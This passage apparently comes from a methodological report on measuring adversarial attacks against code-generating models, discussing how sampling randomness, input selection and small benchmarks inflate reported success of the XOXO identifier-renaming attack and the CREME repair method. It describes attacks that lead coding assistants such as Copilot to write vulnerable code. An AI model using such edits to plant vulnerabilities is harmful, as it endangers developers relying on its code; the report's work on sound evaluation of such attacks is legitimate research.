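| 99% | 1% | 10% | 51% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 39% |

Chance matters for one of Štorek and colleagues' results. They ran their main XOXO experiments at temperature 0, then repeated the attack at temperature 1 on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, which had been the hardest model to break.

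| Tasks | Success at temperature 0 | Average queries | Success at temperature 1 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 50.63% | 492 | 99.56% | 70 |
| MBPP+ | 75.37% | 235 | 97.50% | 63 |

At temperature 1, a model can write a different program each time from the same prompt. Štorek and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes easier at higher temperatures, but they don't report sending the unchanged prompts as many times as the attack queried the model. It's therefore impossible to tell from their figures how much of the effect comes from renaming and how much from asking again.

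Asking the model the same question repeatedly could account for much of the rise. A model that passes a task 98.6% of the time takes 70 tries on average to fail it (calculated here), which matches the average number of queries on HumanEval+. Repetition probably can't account for all of the rise, because it never breaks a task that the model always passes, and many HumanEval+ tasks are simple enough that the model may always pass them.

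The 50.63% at temperature 0 is much better evidence that renaming causes failures, since an unchanged prompt would nearly always produce the same program. The 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee repeatable answers at temperature 0 and the attack averaged 145 queries per task. If Claude passed an unchanged task 99% of the time, it would have a 77% chance of failing at least once in 145 tries (calculated here).

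### Can an attacker use the randomness?

Some attackers don't care whether a model's failure came from their edit or from luck. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that judging a model by its single most likely answer overestimates its robustness, because real users draw many answers. They compare attacks that use the same amount of computation. Their argument is a good reason to measure how often a model fails over many tries, but testers still need to try the unchanged prompt just as often to tell what the edit contributed. More tries also give an automatic judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out.

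A chance success is less useful to the attacker that Štorek and colleagues have in mind. This attacker searches on a private copy of the assistant, but the developer later gets a fresh answer. If the renaming succeeded on the 70th try only because the assistant happened to sample a bad answer, it may have no effect on the answer the developer gets.

If each edit in a search raises the probability of a faulty program from 2% to 3%, 70 tries would find a failure 88% of the time, but 70 tries with the unchanged prompt would find one 76% of the time. The reported success rate would be 88%, although each edit would harm only one more developer in a hundred.

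Temperature 1 is also higher than the settings coding assistants tend to use. Štorek and colleagues intercepted the assistants' network traffic and found temperatures between 0 and 0.2 wherever they could recover the setting. In their demonstration against GitHub Copilot, which ran at 0.1, they did compare the altered code with the original. Copilot consistently wrote vulnerable code after the renaming and never before it, so chance is unlikely to explain that result.

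### Keeping only the prompts that an edit broke

Researchers can also select inputs by the same result that the study is meant to measure. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CREME, a method that makes code generators less sensitive to prompt errors such as typos and missing words. Given a clean prompt and an altered version, CREME copies the model's internal values from the clean run into the altered run, one layer at a time, to find the layer where this restores the most correct programs. It then adjusts that layer so that both prompts produce similar internal values.

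The test of CREME used only prompts whose pass rate fell by at least 0.3 after the alteration. The researchers explain that smaller falls might be random, and that a threshold of 0.5 would have left too few prompts. On these prompts, CREME raised the average pass rate for altered versions from 23% to 37% (calculated here from eight combinations of model, benchmark and type of slip).

Part of this gain may be regression to the mean. The rule tends to select prompts where the model, partly by chance, got the clean version right and the altered one wrong. On a new run, the model would tend to do better on the altered versions even if nobody had changed it.

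Suppose the alterations do no harm, the model passes both versions of every prompt half the time, and the researcher collects ten answers to each version. About 13% of the prompts would still show a fall in pass rate of at least 0.3. On those prompts, the measured pass rates would average 68% for the clean version and 32% for the altered one. On a fresh set of answers, both would average 50%. A repair method that did nothing would therefore seem to raise the pass rate on the altered prompts from 32% to 50%, a relative gain of 58%.

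The threshold therefore removes many random drops, but those that remain look larger than they are. The effect on CREME is probably much smaller than in this example, because Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, at which a model's answers vary less. They don't describe measuring the original model again on the selected prompts, so a reader can't tell how much smaller the effect is.

Regression to the mean would raise the scores of every method tested on these prompts, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than CREME's headline gain of 63%. The best rival, a fine-tuning method called LoRA, reached 34%, about three points below CREME, while another method fell to 18% (calculated here). CREME may well be the best method tested, but its advantage over LoRA is small.

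CREME may also have made the model fail on some of the many altered prompts it had handled correctly before the repair. The selection excludes these prompts from the main results, so those results can't show any such failures. Liu and colleagues did check that pass rates on clean prompts stayed within one point.

### Small eligible sets

Discarding inputs also leaves fewer results to average. For example, GPT 4.1's 50% success rate on CWEval's Python tasks appears to mean only 6 tasks out of 12. That count is based on an assumed total of 25 tasks, which matches the 25 types of weakness that Sternfeld and colleagues list for Python.

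A confidence interval shows how far such a figure might be from the rate on a much larger set of similar tasks. The usual textbook interval works badly for small samples, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead. For a measured rate s on n eligible tasks, its ends are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies it to some of the XOXO results. The task counts and intervals are calculated here.

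| Model and tasks | Eligible tasks | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1, CWEval | 12 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, CWEval | 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, CWEval | 9 | 66.67% | 35% to 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, HumanEval+ | 143 | 50.63% | 43% to 59% |

The CWEval results show that the attack can plant vulnerabilities in all three models' code, but the intervals overlap too much to tell which model is most vulnerable.

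Štorek and colleagues ran the attack on the open models with five random seeds and report the standard deviation, which is 1.76 points for Qwen on HumanEval+. This measures how much the result varies because of randomness in the search. It leaves out the uncertainty from which tasks are in the benchmark, which is much larger here, at about eight points in either direction. Running the same nine tasks five times gives a better estimate for those nine tasks, but it says less about other tasks than running 45 different ones would.

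To measure a success rate near 50% to within ten points, a researcher needs about 96 eligible tasks. If the model solves 48% of tasks before the attack, the benchmark needs about 200 tasks. CWEval has 119 across all five of its languages.

Repeated runs do help show whether a small difference on a fixed benchmark is real, but halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that Bjarnason and colleagues found that detecting a two-point gain in pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36.

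### Running the attack without the edits

The most direct way to measure chance failures is to repeat the experiment with the unchanged prompt. For each eligible task, this control run uses the same temperature, tests and maximum number of queries as the attack, and also stops at the first failure. Limiting it to the attack's average number of queries would undercount chance failures, because that average includes searches that ended early.

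Suppose a study has 100 eligible tasks, with these results:

| | Unchanged prompt failed at least once | Unchanged prompt never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 38 | 22 |
| Attack failed | 7 | 33 |

The attack succeeds on 60% of tasks and the control on 45%, so the edits seem to add 15 percentage points. To check whether that difference could be luck, the researcher can apply McNemar's test to the 29 tasks on which only one of the two succeeded. The attack alone succeeded on 22 and the control alone on 7, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. The edits therefore probably have an effect, though it is much smaller than the attack's 60% success rate.

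The control also catches unstable tests, since a test that fails at random will do so with the unchanged prompt too.

Selecting tasks on more than one run reduces the problem before the attack begins. If the researcher keeps only tasks that the model passes m times in a row, the chance success rate for one further run is

1 − E[pᵐ⁺¹]/E[pᵐ]

In the first example, requiring three passes lowers the success rate expected from chance from 16.7% to 5.6%, and requiring five lowers it to 1.5%. Requiring more passes doesn't rule out chance failures in a long search. A model that passes a task 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing it ten times in a row, and would then almost certainly fail at least once in the next 70 runs. Stricter selection also leaves fewer and easier tasks.

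A researcher can instead keep the original selection but measure the pass rate again before the attack. The researcher chooses the tasks from a first run, measures the pass rate on unchanged prompts in a second, and measures it under attack in a third. In the first example, the pass rate in the second run would be 83.3% instead of 100%, and an attack with no effect would not change it. For CREME, the researcher would choose the prompts using one set of answers and measure the unrepaired model using another.

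The edit that a search picks also needs a fresh test, because a search that tries 70 edits once each will tend to pick one on which the model failed by chance. Running that edit and the original prompt ten more times each would show whether the edit makes failures more common.

Sternfeld and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they repeated their experiment at temperature 0.8. They collected ten answers for every original prompt and every altered one, and compared the numbers of passes using Fisher's exact test. With so few answers, the difference must be large to be statistically significant. If the original prompt passes all ten times, the altered one has to fail at least five times for the p-value to be below 0.05 (this report's calculation).

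They also corrected for the number of tests. Their main experiment tried 18 alterations of every token (a word or part of a word) in prompts that averaged at least 100 tokens, or at least 1,800 alterations for a typical prompt. If none of 1,800 alterations had any effect, testing them at the usual 5% level would still flag about 90 by chance (calculated here). After the correction, some alterations still had a significant effect in every combination of model and language, and the overall pattern resembled the one at temperature 0. At that temperature, for example, adding a stray "V" to the word "otherwise" led DeepSeek Coder to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder.

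### Comparing the attack with harmless edits

At temperature 0, an unchanged prompt almost always gives the same answer, so rerunning it as a control will show hardly any failures. Much of an attack's success may still come from the number of edits it tries. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested CodeGen-16B-mono on one to ten random variants of each prompt. The measured performance loss grew with the number of variants, even though the model's answers involved no randomness.

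To learn whether a particular kind of edit matters, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with other edits of about the same size. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison using 919 medical questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. Without the second figure, the first might look like bias. They then reexamined an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. With rewording as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce if each test used the 5% level.

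Ashury-Tahan and colleagues similarly describe harmless changes to prompts as different ways of adding noise. They found that different types of change had largely interchangeable effects.

Štorek and colleagues compared their guided search with renaming that didn't use the model's confidence as a guide. Against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on HumanEval+, the guided search succeeded on 50.63% of eligible tasks and the unguided renaming on 43.50%. The guidance therefore added about seven points, and most of the attack's success came from trying many renamings. The attack is still as dangerous at temperature 0, where a renaming that works once will usually work again, but a high success rate is weak evidence that the search itself is good.

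Running each altered prompt only once doesn't separate the effect of the alteration from randomness in the model's answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of the variation in a model's results comes from changes in how a question is presented, rather than from differences in difficulty between questions. If B is that share for one model on one benchmark, and a is the model's accuracy, then a randomly chosen variant will overturn B(1 − a) of the answers that were right under another variant. With B at one half and 80% accuracy, that is 10% (the formula and the example are calculated here). Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so B also includes any randomness in the model's answers, and they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.
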